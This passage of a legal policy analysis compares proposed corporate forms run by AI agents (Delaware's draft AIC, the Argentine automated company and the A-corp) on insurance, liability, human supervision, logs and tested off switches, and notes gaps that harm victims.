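Insurance sold at a single price compensates the victims but doesn't make the investor more careful. The same is true of having the developer pay when it can't see what precautions she takes. Personal liability for carelessness gives her a strong reason to supervise, but the shareholders still lose $1.75 million if her careful oversight fails. A legislature that wanted both compensation and careful oversight could combine personal liability with insurance, as long as the insurer charged careless owners more.

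The figures depend on a formula that assumes oversight works well. If supervising agents turns out to be much less effective, the developer would have to do more of the prevention.

### Checking the three proposals

Of the three designs, Delaware's draft has the most safeguards, but it leaves the important amounts and tests to officials.

| Safeguard | Delaware draft | Argentine automated company | A-corp |
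|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or insurance | Minimum not yet set, insurance optional | Shareholders generally choose the capital | Neither is part of the core design |
| Pooled liability | No rule | Only if a court disregards the companies | Only through veil piercing |
| Developer pays the shortfall | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law, such as negligence |
| Human with real control | Human representative, who need not supervise | Human representative in some companies, who may only carry out decisions | Named human owner, who need not supervise |
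| Way to trace the owner | Public record of the member, which may be an LLC | Public company registry | Public record of human owners, plus signed acts |
| Logs | Yes, written by the agent | Not required | Signatures, but not reasons |
| Tested off switch | Sworn statement, no test required | Not required | Not part of the core design |

The A-corp depends more than the others on how courts later rule. Arbel and colleagues want courts to develop rules of human responsibility "aggressively" as A-corps mature, and to have little patience with owners who abuse the form. That could give owners a strong incentive to keep overseeing, but they would learn how strong only after the first few cases.

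Delaware's draft also works against an AIC's victims by generally requiring the AIC to reimburse its member for costs the member incurs in a lawsuit because of its position, unless the claim arises from the member's breach of its duties or of the rule on payouts. A holding company that had to pay the drug maker's shareholders might therefore claim the money back from the AIC and compete with those shareholders for the same $250,000.

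The draft's committee may attach conditions to each approval, so it could close some of these gaps without waiting for the legislature. It could require insurance that covers harm to strangers and a shutdown drill before the agent makes its first trade.
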